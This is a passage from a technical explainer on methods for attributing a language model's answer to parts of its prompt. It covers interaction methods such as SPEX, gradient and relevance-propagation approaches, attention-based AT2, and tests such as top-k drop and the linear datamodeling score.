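Xiao and colleagues avoid these runs by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. For every token in the context, they store a numerical representation of the text before it. To explain an answer token, they find the stored texts most similar to the text before that token and count the tokens that followed them as votes for the next token. Computing exact Shapley values for this vote takes a number of steps proportional to n² instead of 2ⁿ. But a context token can receive positive credit only if it is identical to the answer token. The method can therefore find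 the "1932" that matches the answer, but it can't credit "same year as the station" for helping the model produce that answer.

### Finding interactions among many sources

A context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and 152,096 triples, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Methods that do so are limited to about 20 sources. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles about 1,000 by relying on the observation that only a few combinations have much effect.

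In an example from SPEX, a film review contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress." Methods that give each word its own score treat "never" and "fails" as separately positive. SPEX finds that the two words together make the sentence positive.

SPEX describes the model's output with a Fourier transform, which has one coefficient for every combination T of sources:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S)$$

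Here f(S) is the output when only the sources in S remain. The coefficient compares runs that keep an even number of the sources in T with runs that keep an odd number. For the pair of sentences above, it is a quarter of the interaction score, so it equals −0.2 when either sentence alone is enough and +0.2 when both are needed.

Computing every coefficient would again take 2ⁿ runs, so SPEX chooses sets of runs from which it can compute the sums of batches of coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, most batches contain at most one large coefficient. To find which combination a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with certain sources switched, masking those it had kept and keeping those it had masked. The batch total changes sign if the switched sources include an odd number of members of the combination. After enough switches, the pattern of sign changes identifies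 the combination, just as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has found from the batch totals and searches the batches again for others.

Kang and colleagues tested how well SPEX predicts a model's output when random parts of the input are missing. On long inputs, it did up to 20 percent better than methods that score each source separately. The drawback is that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 sources, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

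ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX because it uses a second regularity. When a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. To measure this, Butler and colleagues listed the combinations with the largest coefficients in 20 examples of review classification and image captioning. For each combination, they checked what share of the combinations formed by removing one member were also on the list, and the average was above 80 percent.

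ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked versions of the input. It then predicts the model's outputs with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. A decision tree splits on one source and then, within each branch, on another, so it readily learns that one source matters only when another is present. ProxySPEX computes the Fourier coefficients from the trained trees, without running the language model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on the two tasks Butler and colleagues examined.

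They compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, the regression that ContextCite uses. As the number of runs grew, ProxySPEX kept improving but LASSO stopped, because a linear model can't represent interactions. With the same number of runs, SPEX often did worse than LASSO. ProxySPEX might still miss a combination that has an effect only as a whole. If an answer were likely when exactly one of two sentences was present, but unlikely with both or neither, each sentence would have a coefficient of zero and the trees would have no useful first split. Such cases are probably rare in ordinary text.

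An analyst who only needs the few most important tokens can search for them directly. *JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) looks for the k tokens whose joint removal most reduces the probability of the original answer. An earlier version of the paper, *XPrompt* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), explains why this differs from removing tokens one at a time. In the prompt "Write a story about a doctor and his patient", the model can infer either "doctor" or "patient" from the other, so removing one alone changes little. The paper argues that single deletions would rank "his" as the most important word.

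JoPA uses gradients to compute how sensitive the answer's probability is to each token, and masks the k most sensitive tokens. It then repeatedly swaps a masked token for an unmasked one, choosing sensitive tokens more often, and keeps the swap if the answer becomes less likely. Computing the gradients requires white-box access.

Chang and colleagues tested the search on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, with k = 3. For Llama 2 on a set of news texts, masking the three chosen tokens reduced the probability of the original answer to 60 percent of its initial value on average, compared with 91 percent for the top three tokens from single deletions and 94 percent for three random tokens. The advantage was much smaller for Vicuna, at 32 percent against 38.

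The search returns a set of tokens but doesn't show how they interact. With k = 2 and sentences as sources, it would return A and B in both versions of the bridge passage. The analyst also has to choose k, and with k = 1 the search would find nothing useful when either sentence alone is enough.

### What to put in place of a removed source

These methods also differ in how they remove a source. ContextCite deletes the text, while SPEX and ProxySPEX replace it with a mask marker. Other methods substitute different text or average over all possible replacements. The choice determines what the original prompt is compared with.

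| Method | What the model reads instead of "The bridge opened in 1932" | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Neighbouring text may no longer make sense |
| Masking | A marker or blank of similar length | The marker may be unfamiliar to the model |
| Substitution | "The bridge opened in 1947" | The score depends on the substitute |
| Averaging | Every possible token at one position, weighted by how well it fits | Very high cost |

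Masking suits models such as DistilBERT, a small text classifier whose training included filling in masked words. The mask marker may be unfamiliar to a model trained only to continue text, so part of the score may come from the marker itself.

Substitution can produce much larger scores than deletion because the new text may support a different answer. With the sentence deleted, the model still assigned 1932 a probability of 0.15. If the date in the passage were changed to 1947 instead, that probability might fall to 0.02, and the score would rise from 1.79 to ln(0.90/0.02) = 3.81. Deletion shows how much the answer depends on having the information at all, while this substitution shows how readily the model's answer follows a changed date. A random or similar word is less likely to introduce a specific competing answer, but the score still depends on which word is used.

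Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a substitute by averaging over all of them. In simplified notation, with x for the prompt, their score for the token at position i is

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(R \mid x)}{\sum_t q_i(t)\, p(R \mid x_{i \to t})}$$

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. The last factor is the probability of the answer when t is at position i, and q_i(t) is the model's probability of t at that position, given the rest of the prompt. Language models predict only from left to right, so the method has to calculate q_i(t) with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of t given the preceding text by the probability of the following text given t and the preceding text, then scales the results to add up to 1.

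Suppose the only words that could plausibly replace "opened" in the bridge sentence are "appeared" and "closed". The model gives the three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the probability of the answer 1932 is 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30 with each word respectively. The weighted average is 0.82, so "opened" gets a score of ln(0.90/0.82), or 0.09. Because the average includes the original word, a word that the context makes certain always scores zero, even if the model relies on it. The score therefore measures what a token adds to the information in the rest of the prompt.

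A negative score means that other tokens would have made the answer more likely on average. Shilpika and colleagues found one when they gave Llama-3.2-1B a prompt that began with the label "Passage" and included a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched. The model gave the right year but then began commenting on grammar. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model preferred a token that would have turned the label into something like "Sentence". When they changed the label to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer, beginning with "The answer is 1997."

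The number of runs needed for averaging limits its use. Scoring one prompt token takes a run for every token in the vocabulary, which can be more than 100,000. Shilpika and colleagues suggest restricting the sum to the most likely tokens, but leave this to future work. They tested the method on seven short prompts and on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In most cases it outperformed or came close to five other methods, including LIME and a method that masks one token at a time.

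They also warn that log-probabilities can vary slightly between identical runs on a graphics processor, because the processor may add numbers in a different order. This matters for any method that subtracts one log-probability from another. An analyst can run the unchanged prompt several times and ignore scores no larger than the variation between those runs.

### Models that return only text

The methods so far need the probability of a fixed answer, which many closed models no longer provide. An analyst can still remove part of the prompt, generate a new answer, and compare it with the original.

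The simplest target is how often the original answer appears. Suppose the model answers 1932 in 18 of 20 runs with the full bridge passage and in 3 of 20 without the sentence that gives the date. The drop is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.10. This is precise enough to show that the sentence matters, but not to rank sources with similar effects. The method also needs many runs, 420 for a passage of 20 sentences. A difference in frequency is safer here than a difference in log frequency, which becomes infinite if the answer never appears after a deletion.

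Counting works only for short answers that the model can repeat exactly. For longer ones, an analyst can measure the change in meaning. PIZZA, an open-source library from the research company Leap, converts the old and new answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how far apart they are. The library can remove tokens or replace them with either a chosen token or similar ones. Leap built it for closed models such as GPT-4, so it uses the tokens and embeddings of GPT-2, an older open model, as a stand-in. Leap acknowledges that this may hide important details.

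Embeddings can also miss a change that matters. They may place "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1923" close together, since the sentences differ in only one number. And when a model samples its answers, the wording varies even with the same prompt. If pairs of answers to the unchanged prompt have an average similarity of 0.95, a similarity of 0.94 after a deletion is no evidence that the deleted text mattered.

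PIZZA can also save runs by first removing overlapping chunks of the prompt, then splitting only those whose removal changes the answer by more than a threshold. When a tenth of the tokens matter, this can take a fraction of the runs needed for removing each token individually. When every token matters and the threshold is badly chosen, it can take four times as many.

Leap demonstrates the library on a question that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got wrong. Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils". John then enters the room, and the model has to state what he thinks is in the box. The prompt ends with "Answer in 1 word". These are some of the scores:

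| Part of the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| "apple" | 0.36 |
| "Mary" | 0.32 |
| "Answer", "in", "1", "word" | 0.14, 0.26, 0.27, 0.31 |
| Each token of "pencils" | 0.09 |

Leap concludes that the instruction to answer in one word mattered more than the contents of the box. That is true if the scores of the instruction's four tokens are added, which gives 0.98. But "apple" has the highest score of any single token, and the instruction's tokens average only 0.25. Removing the whole instruction in one run and "apple" in another would have been a fairer comparison. When Leap changed the instruction, the model's answer improved. This is better evidence than the map, although it is a single example.

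The scores for "pencils" are low, even though John should rely on the label. Almost every token from the end of the first sentence to "John" has a score of 0.08 or 0.09. The search probably removed this text as one chunk and, because this changed little, did not split it further. If so, these scores apply to the whole chunk and are weak evidence about individual words.

An open model can also score the closed model's answer, much as AttriBoT uses a small model in place of a large one. However, Liu and colleagues found their high correlations between models of the same family, which share an architecture and training data. An open model from another company may have learned different facts and may rely on different parts of the prompt.

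Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a substitute on the closed model's answers. They first collect many prompts and responses and train a network to give each pair a number called its energy, which should be low for genuine pairs and high for mismatched ones, such as part of a prompt with part of the response to another prompt. They then train a second network to select as few prompt sentences as possible, choosing those that have low energy with the part of the response to be explained.

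The training takes 20,000 queries to the closed model, after which each explanation takes none. Rezaee and colleagues compare this with a version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt, so their method uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. But that figure depends on LIME's generous query allowance. Their prompts average about 15 sentences, so leave-one-out with one generated answer per deletion would take about 16 queries per prompt. The trained network would use fewer queries than leave-one-out only after 1,250 prompts, or after 125 if the analyst repeated every run ten times.

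To test the explanations, they asked the model to write biographies from lists of facts. They then checked whether the model repeated a particular statement with only the selected facts, and with only the remaining ones. The difference between the two results on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.108 for their method, 0.131 for the text-only version of LIME, and −0.244 for random selection. On Gemma 2 9B, their method scored 0.228 and LIME 0.250.

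The network is therefore nearly as accurate as LIME on this task and, once trained, much faster. It learns which prompt sentences usually go with which response sentences. Unlike LIME, it explains a new answer without changing the prompt or running the model again, so Rezaee and colleagues describe its results as observational, not causal. If the closed model ignored a relevant sentence and answered from memory, the network could still select that sentence because it fits the answer.

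## Scoring prompt parts from inside the model

An analyst who has the model's weights can score all parts of a prompt in one or a few passes, instead of rerunning the model for every deletion. Several families of methods do this using values the model computes while producing its answer. They approximate the effect of removing each part, so the accuracy of their scores depends on the accuracy of the approximation.

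A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A forward pass computes the output from the embeddings. A backward pass then starts from the output and computes the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each number in the embeddings. One backward pass covers every token in the prompt.

### Gradients and the local slope

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, describe two common ways to turn a gradient into one score per token. If f is the target and x_{t,k} is the k-th number in the embedding of token t, they are

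$$\text{gradient norm: } \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,k}}\right| \qquad\qquad \text{gradient times input: } \sum_k x_{t,k}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,k}}$$

Suppose a token's embedding is (2, −1) and its gradient is (0.3, 0.5). The gradient's L1 norm is 0.8, but gradient times input is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The norm measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's embedding. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the token supports the answer or counts against it. Gradient times input estimates how much the target would drop if the embedding were ablated by setting it to zero. The estimate would be exact if the output were a linear function of the embeddings.

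Language models are not linear, so the estimate can be far off, as the bridge example shows. Suppose we fade in the sentence with the date by multiplying its embeddings by a factor that grows from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the log-odds of 1932 rise linearly with this factor, and that its probability rises from 0.15 to 0.90, as it did when we restored the deleted sentence.

| Share of the embeddings present | Probability of 1932 | Slope of the log-probability |
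|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 3.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

Gradient times input uses only the slope at the actual prompt, shown in the last row, so it gives the sentence a score of 0.39, compared with 1.79 from leave-one-out. That slope is 3.93 times one minus the probability, so the score shrinks as the probability approaches one. A logit doesn't level off like this, so the choice of model score matters here too.

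The slope can also be exactly zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both gradient scores are zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

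### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this problem by averaging the slope over the whole path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. For the i-th number in the input, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A token's score is the sum of the scores for each number in its embedding. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues used between 20 and 300 points. In the bridge example, 20 points give a score of 1.72 and 200 points give 1.78, close to the true drop of 1.79.

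This agreement follows from a property called completeness. The scores of all inputs add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Leave-one-out has no such guarantee, as the two bridge sentences showed. Integrated Gradients also gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function, because it depends only on the function's gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance.

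The baseline represents the absence of information, usually a black picture for images and an embedding of all zeros for text. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores divide up the whole output. The log-probability of an answer is rarely near zero for a blank prompt, so the scores explain only the rise from the blank prompt to the real one, and a different baseline would give different scores. The path from the baseline to the prompt is also artificial, since an embedding partway along it usually matches no real token. Later versions of the method follow other paths, and Nguyen notes that this changes the scores.

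Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how the method divides it among the inputs. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of its two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these two answers somewhat subjective. A low score for a sentence therefore doesn't show that removing it would have little effect on the output.

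### Where completeness fails

Completeness also requires the output to change smoothly along the path, which isn't true of some models. Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and uses only the best few. As Integrated Gradients moves from the blank baseline to the real prompt, the router switches experts and the output can jump. Gradients don't capture these jumps, just as the slope on the flat part of each stair is zero even though the staircase rises.

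Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE-1B-7B with 60 questions, comparing normal routing, which the model recomputes at every point on the path, with frozen routing, which always uses the experts chosen for the real prompt. The residual is the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change, so zero would mean exact completeness.

| Points on the path | Median residual, routing recomputed | Median residual, routing frozen |
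|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With recomputed routing, using more points did not reliably reduce the residual. With frozen routing, the residual fell steadily, and at 50 points it was lower for all 60 questions. The same code was accurate to within 0.001 percent on a linear model, where the right scores are known, so a programming error is unlikely. Two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral-8x7B, behaved similarly in a smaller trial. The drawback of freezing the routing is that a token no longer gets credit for influencing which experts the model uses.

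The ranking of tokens can still be useful when the residual is large. Nguyen deleted the highest-scoring tokens first and compared the effect with deletion in random order. The attribution ranking did better for 91 percent of the answer tokens, and its performance was only weakly related to the size of the residual. An analyst can therefore use such scores to decide which tokens to examine, but needs to check the residual before reporting that a sentence "accounts for 40 percent" of an answer.

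### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output. It treats the logit of the chosen token as a quantity of relevance, then passes this quantity back through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the embeddings. Each neuron (one of the numbers that a layer computes) divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it:

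$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + \varepsilon_j}\, R_j$$

Here x_i is the value of input i, w_{ij} is its weight in neuron j, and ε_j is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If three inputs contribute 6, 3 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 4, they receive 3, 1.5 and −0.5. The total stays at 4, apart from small amounts that constants in the network absorb. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the final scores equal leave-one-out scores in a purely linear network.

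This rule is not enough for transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models, because of their attention heads. When the model processes a token, each head compares it with other tokens, and a function called softmax converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the other tokens' value vectors, which carry their information. This average is a sum of products, weight times value, and both factors depend on the prompt. The rule for sums can't divide a product between its factors, since neither factor of 2 × 3 supplies a particular part of the 6.

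Two versions of LRP handle products differently. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. In the bridge example, it could credit the date whose information a head copied, but not the words "In what year" for directing the head's attention to the date. AttnLRP gives half the relevance to the weight and half to the value. It then passes the weight's half back through the softmax, using

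$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_j R_{a_j}\Big)$$

where z_i is the result of a comparison and a_i is the weight that softmax makes of it. Each comparison is itself built from products, between a "query" vector for the current token and a "key" vector for the other one, so AttnLRP again gives half to each.

### When the order of multiplication changes the scores

You et al. show that splitting relevance equally between the two factors of a product breaks implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Suppose a relevance of 24 is passed back through 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets 12 and the 2 and 3 get 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the 3 and 4 get 6 each.

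| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP rule, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP rule, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Setting any of the three numbers to zero makes the product zero, so leave-one-out gives each one a score of 24 regardless of the order. Those scores add up to three times the output. Shapley values would also score the three equally, but at 8 each, which adds up to the output of 24.

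To test this in a trained network, You and colleagues built two small image classifiers with the same weights that differed only in the order of two multiplications. Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out each gave identical scores for both networks, but the AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Standard attention has a softmax between the multiplications, which prevents a simple reordering. Neither classifier had one, so the experiment doesn't show how much the problem affects a real language model.

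You et al. then compared several methods with leave-one-out on BERT, which they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews came from two datasets, SST, which consists of single sentences, and IMDB, which has longer reviews. The table shows each method's average correlation with leave-one-out scores.

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
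| Attention rollout (attention weights multiplied across layers) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

CP-LRP matched leave-one-out much more closely than AttnLRP did on short texts, and about equally well on long ones. Because CP-LRP skips the softmax, You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers.

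The softmax rule relies on a local slope, so it has the same weakness as gradient times input. Suppose two tokens have comparison results of 5 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.993 and 0.007. The slope predicts that lowering the 5 to 0 would reduce the first weight by 0.03. Both weights would actually become 0.5, so the first would fall by 0.49.

Agreement with leave-one-out does not prove that a method is accurate, though. You et al. also deleted tokens in order of their scores, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measured the gap between the two results, where a wider gap means a better ranking. On IMDB, the gap for leave-one-out was less than half the gap for either version of LRP, probably because long reviews often repeat their verdict and leave-one-out misses repeats.

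### A test with grammar

Arras and colleagues evaluated attribution methods without relying on deletion. They collected about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and explained the choice with a contrastive target, as Yin and Neubig did. A good method should give the verb's subject a high score. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens when the model chose correctly.

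| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |
| Gradient norm | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| ALTI-Logit | | 86.7% | 69.0% |

ALTI-Logit also divides the logit among the tokens and treats attention weights as constant, but it doesn't trace relevance back through the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately.

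On Llama, the most recent of the three models, both gradient scores were only a little better than random, while AttnLRP found the subject in almost nine cases out of ten. On GPT-2, AttnLRP did worse than both methods that hold attention constant. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between model families. Their results also seem to conflict with those of You and colleagues, who found CP-LRP better than AttnLRP on BERT. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so both may be right. An analyst can't assume that the best method for one model will be best for another.

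### Running LRP on a new model

LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, but it needs a rule for every kind of operation in the network. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, report that LXT, the standard software for AttnLRP, supports only a short list of models, including Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, and Qwen 2 and 3, and needs a modified copy of each model's code. Their alternative, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. These rules covered 99.92 percent of the operations in 15 networks without model-specific code.

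Arras and colleagues found a simpler way to run both versions of LRP. They change how the program computes certain operations so that the outputs stay the same but ordinary gradient times input gives the LRP scores. For a product, the program treats half of the result as a constant, which halves the gradient and therefore the relevance. Their method ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as LXT.

The number of passes only roughly predicts running time. On an image model, Lee and Millan Arias processed about 60 images a second with ordinary gradient times input, 10 with DynamicLRP and 6 with LXT, even though all three use one forward and one backward pass. Integrated Gradients ran out of memory on the same 12-gigabyte graphics card.

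### Why averaged attention misleads

Attention weights are tempting as attribution scores because the model computes them anyway. They seem to show which tokens the model "looked at", and a common shortcut is to average them over all layers and heads. There are several reasons why this average can be wrong:

- A weight says nothing about the size of the value vector it multiplies. A head can give a token a large weight and still take almost nothing from it.
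- After the first layer, the values at one position already contain information from other tokens. Attention to the full stop of a sentence may really be use of the whole sentence.
- Tokens without content, such as the start marker, also attract attention.
- Heads do different jobs, and the average counts them all equally.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) illustrates the last problem with a report on an American football game. Asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal, the model Phi-3.5-mini correctly answers 21 yards. One head in layer 19 gives most of its attention to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the kicker's three field goals. Two other heads attend to apparently unrelated parts of the report. Averaging attention across all the heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

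### Learning which heads to trust

The method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, AT2, keeps the attention weights but learns how much each head should count. For a source s, it adds up the attention that a head gives to the tokens of s and averages this over the tokens of the answer. The score of the source is then

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

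where A_{ℓh}(s) is the attention from head h of layer ℓ, and θ_{ℓh} is that head's coefficient. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients, which stay the same for every prompt.

In a constructed example with two heads, the useful head gives source A an attention of 0.6 and source B 0.1, while the other head gives A 0.1 and B 0.7. A plain average ranks B first, with 0.40 against 0.35. Coefficients of 3 for the useful head and 0.2 for the other put A first, with a score of 1.82 against 0.44.

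AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations:

1. Collect example prompts and let the model answer them.
2. For each example, hide a random half of the source tokens, on average, from every attention head. Record the log-odds of the original answer, as ContextCite does.
3. Predict the effect of each ablation by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the recorded log-odds.

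Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite, at 32 ablations per answer, would need as many passes to explain 2,000 answers, so AT2 saves computation only for someone with many answers to explain from the same model. After training, AT2 needs no new ablations, and in their tests it was nearly as accurate as methods that run many for every answer.

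A correlation doesn't change if all the predictions double, so training on correlation leaves the size of a score with no fixed meaning. A source that scores 2 should matter more than one that scores 1 in the same answer, but a score of 2 doesn't mean that removing the source would lower the log-probability by 2.

The coefficients also describe how the model uses its heads on average, so AT2 will probably miss an unusual head that the model relies on for a particular prompt. An analyst can check an important result by deleting the top-scoring sources and measuring the drop directly.

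Some fast software for running models doesn't store the attention weights, so the analyst has to recompute the relevant ones from the model's other internal values. This takes extra time but doesn't require running the model again.

### Adding curvature

Gradients fail when the slope changes between the full prompt and the prompt without a token. Second-order methods therefore also measure curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. If g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, a table of all second derivatives, then a change δ in the embeddings changes the target by approximately

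$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

In the bridge example, the slope alone predicts a drop of 0.39. Adding the curvature at the full prompt raises the prediction to 1.09, which closes half the gap to the true drop of 1.79. The Hessian also has entries for pairs of tokens, which show whether changing one token alters the effect of another.

The full Hessian is far too large to compute. A prompt of 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has about 2 million inputs, so the Hessian would have more than 4 trillion entries. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, instead multiply it by random vectors, which a program can do without writing out the whole table. Their score for token i is

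$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

M_i measures how much information can flow from token i to the answer through attention, taking the size of the value vectors into account. S_i is the total size of the token's curvature, ignoring signs. I_i measures how much masking the token changes the model's next-token probabilities. β and γ default to 0.5. M_i, S_i and I_i can't be negative, so HETA doesn't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

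The argument for curvature is weaker than it first appears, because the curvature is zero in the example Pramanik and colleagues use to motivate it. They consider the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero although larger inputs would raise the output. The function is flat around that point, so its curvature is zero too. Only the masking term could detect an effect there, and only if masking moved the input out of the flat region. Pramanik and colleagues also show that Integrated Gradients gives zero for this function along a path from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), which is the correct result for this comparison because the output is zero at both ends.

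Their experiments suggest that the parts work better together. When they varied the weights β and γ on one model, equal weights gave an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the masking term alone and 0.68 for curvature alone. The F1 score measures overlap with the tokens that GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked as relevant.

It is less clear how much HETA improves on other methods. On one set of prompts, HETA scored 10.3 on a measure called Soft-NC, and Integrated Gradients scored 1.87. But on a more standard deletion test with the same model and prompts, they scored 0.60 and 0.52. Another measure subtracts the share of attribution on an irrelevant passage from the share on the relevant one. Since the shares add up to 1, the result can't be greater than 1, but the paper reports values up to 5.10.

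The reported running time is also hard to reconcile with the method. The masking term needs a separate model run for every token, or about half a million runs for 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens. The paper reports 455 seconds in total for a model with 6 billion parameters on one graphics processor. That is less than a millisecond per run, too little for a model of this size, so the figure probably excludes this step or reflects a shortened version of it. Timing HETA on a few prompts before using it more widely would give a better estimate.

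### Access, cost and known failures

All of these methods need white-box access, but they use different parts of the model. The compute requirements below are for one target, such as the log-probability of a whole answer. Explaining each answer token separately multiplies the number of backward passes.

| Family | What the analyst needs | Cost per answer | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm and gradient times input | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Scores shrink where the output has levelled off |
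| Integrated Gradients | Gradients and a baseline | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Scores depend on the baseline, and may not add up in mixture-of-experts models |
| CP-LRP | Gradients or internal values, with a rule for each operation | One forward and one backward pass | Gives no credit for directing attention |
| AttnLRP | The same as CP-LRP | One forward and one backward pass | Scores can depend on the order of multiplication, and the softmax rule adds error |
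| Averaged attention | Attention weights | No extra pass if the software saved the weights | Counts relevant and irrelevant heads equally and ignores the values |
| AT2 | Attention weights, and ablations for training | Less than one forward pass, after about 64,000 for training | Can miss heads that matter only for unusual prompts |
| HETA | Attention weights, value vectors, second derivatives and output probabilities | Several second-derivative calculations and one masked run per token | Has no sign, and its curvature term is zero where the output is flat |

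## Testing whether attribution scores are right

An attribution method produces scores for any prompt, and it is hard to tell from the scores alone whether they are right. Researchers therefore test the predictions that the scores imply. If a method ranks a sentence highly, removing that sentence should make the answer less likely.

### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

The most direct test removes the k highest-scoring sources together and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define this top-k log-probability drop as

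$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus T_k, Q)$$

where T_k contains the k sources with the highest scores. A larger drop means a better ranking. In the bridge example with k = 1, the drop is 1.79 if a method ranks the sentence with the date first, and near zero if it ranks an irrelevant sentence first.

No method can score higher than exact leave-one-out on this test at k = 1, because leave-one-out finds the single source whose removal causes the largest drop. Another method can score higher at k = 2, because leave-one-out can miss two sentences that both give the date. In the earlier example, removing both would cause a drop of 2.20.

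The top-k drop ignores every source outside the top k. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores at once. The analyst deletes many random sets of sources and records the answer's probability each time. For each shortened context C_j, the scores of the remaining sources add up to a prediction, and the LDS is the rank correlation ρ between the actual probabilities and the predictions:

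$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{p(R \mid C_j, Q)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{s_i \in C_j} \tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

An LDS of 1 means that the scores put all the deletions in the right order. But if one sentence decides the answer and the others have only tiny effects, a method that finds that sentence and gives the others a score of zero will still have an LDS of about 0.87.

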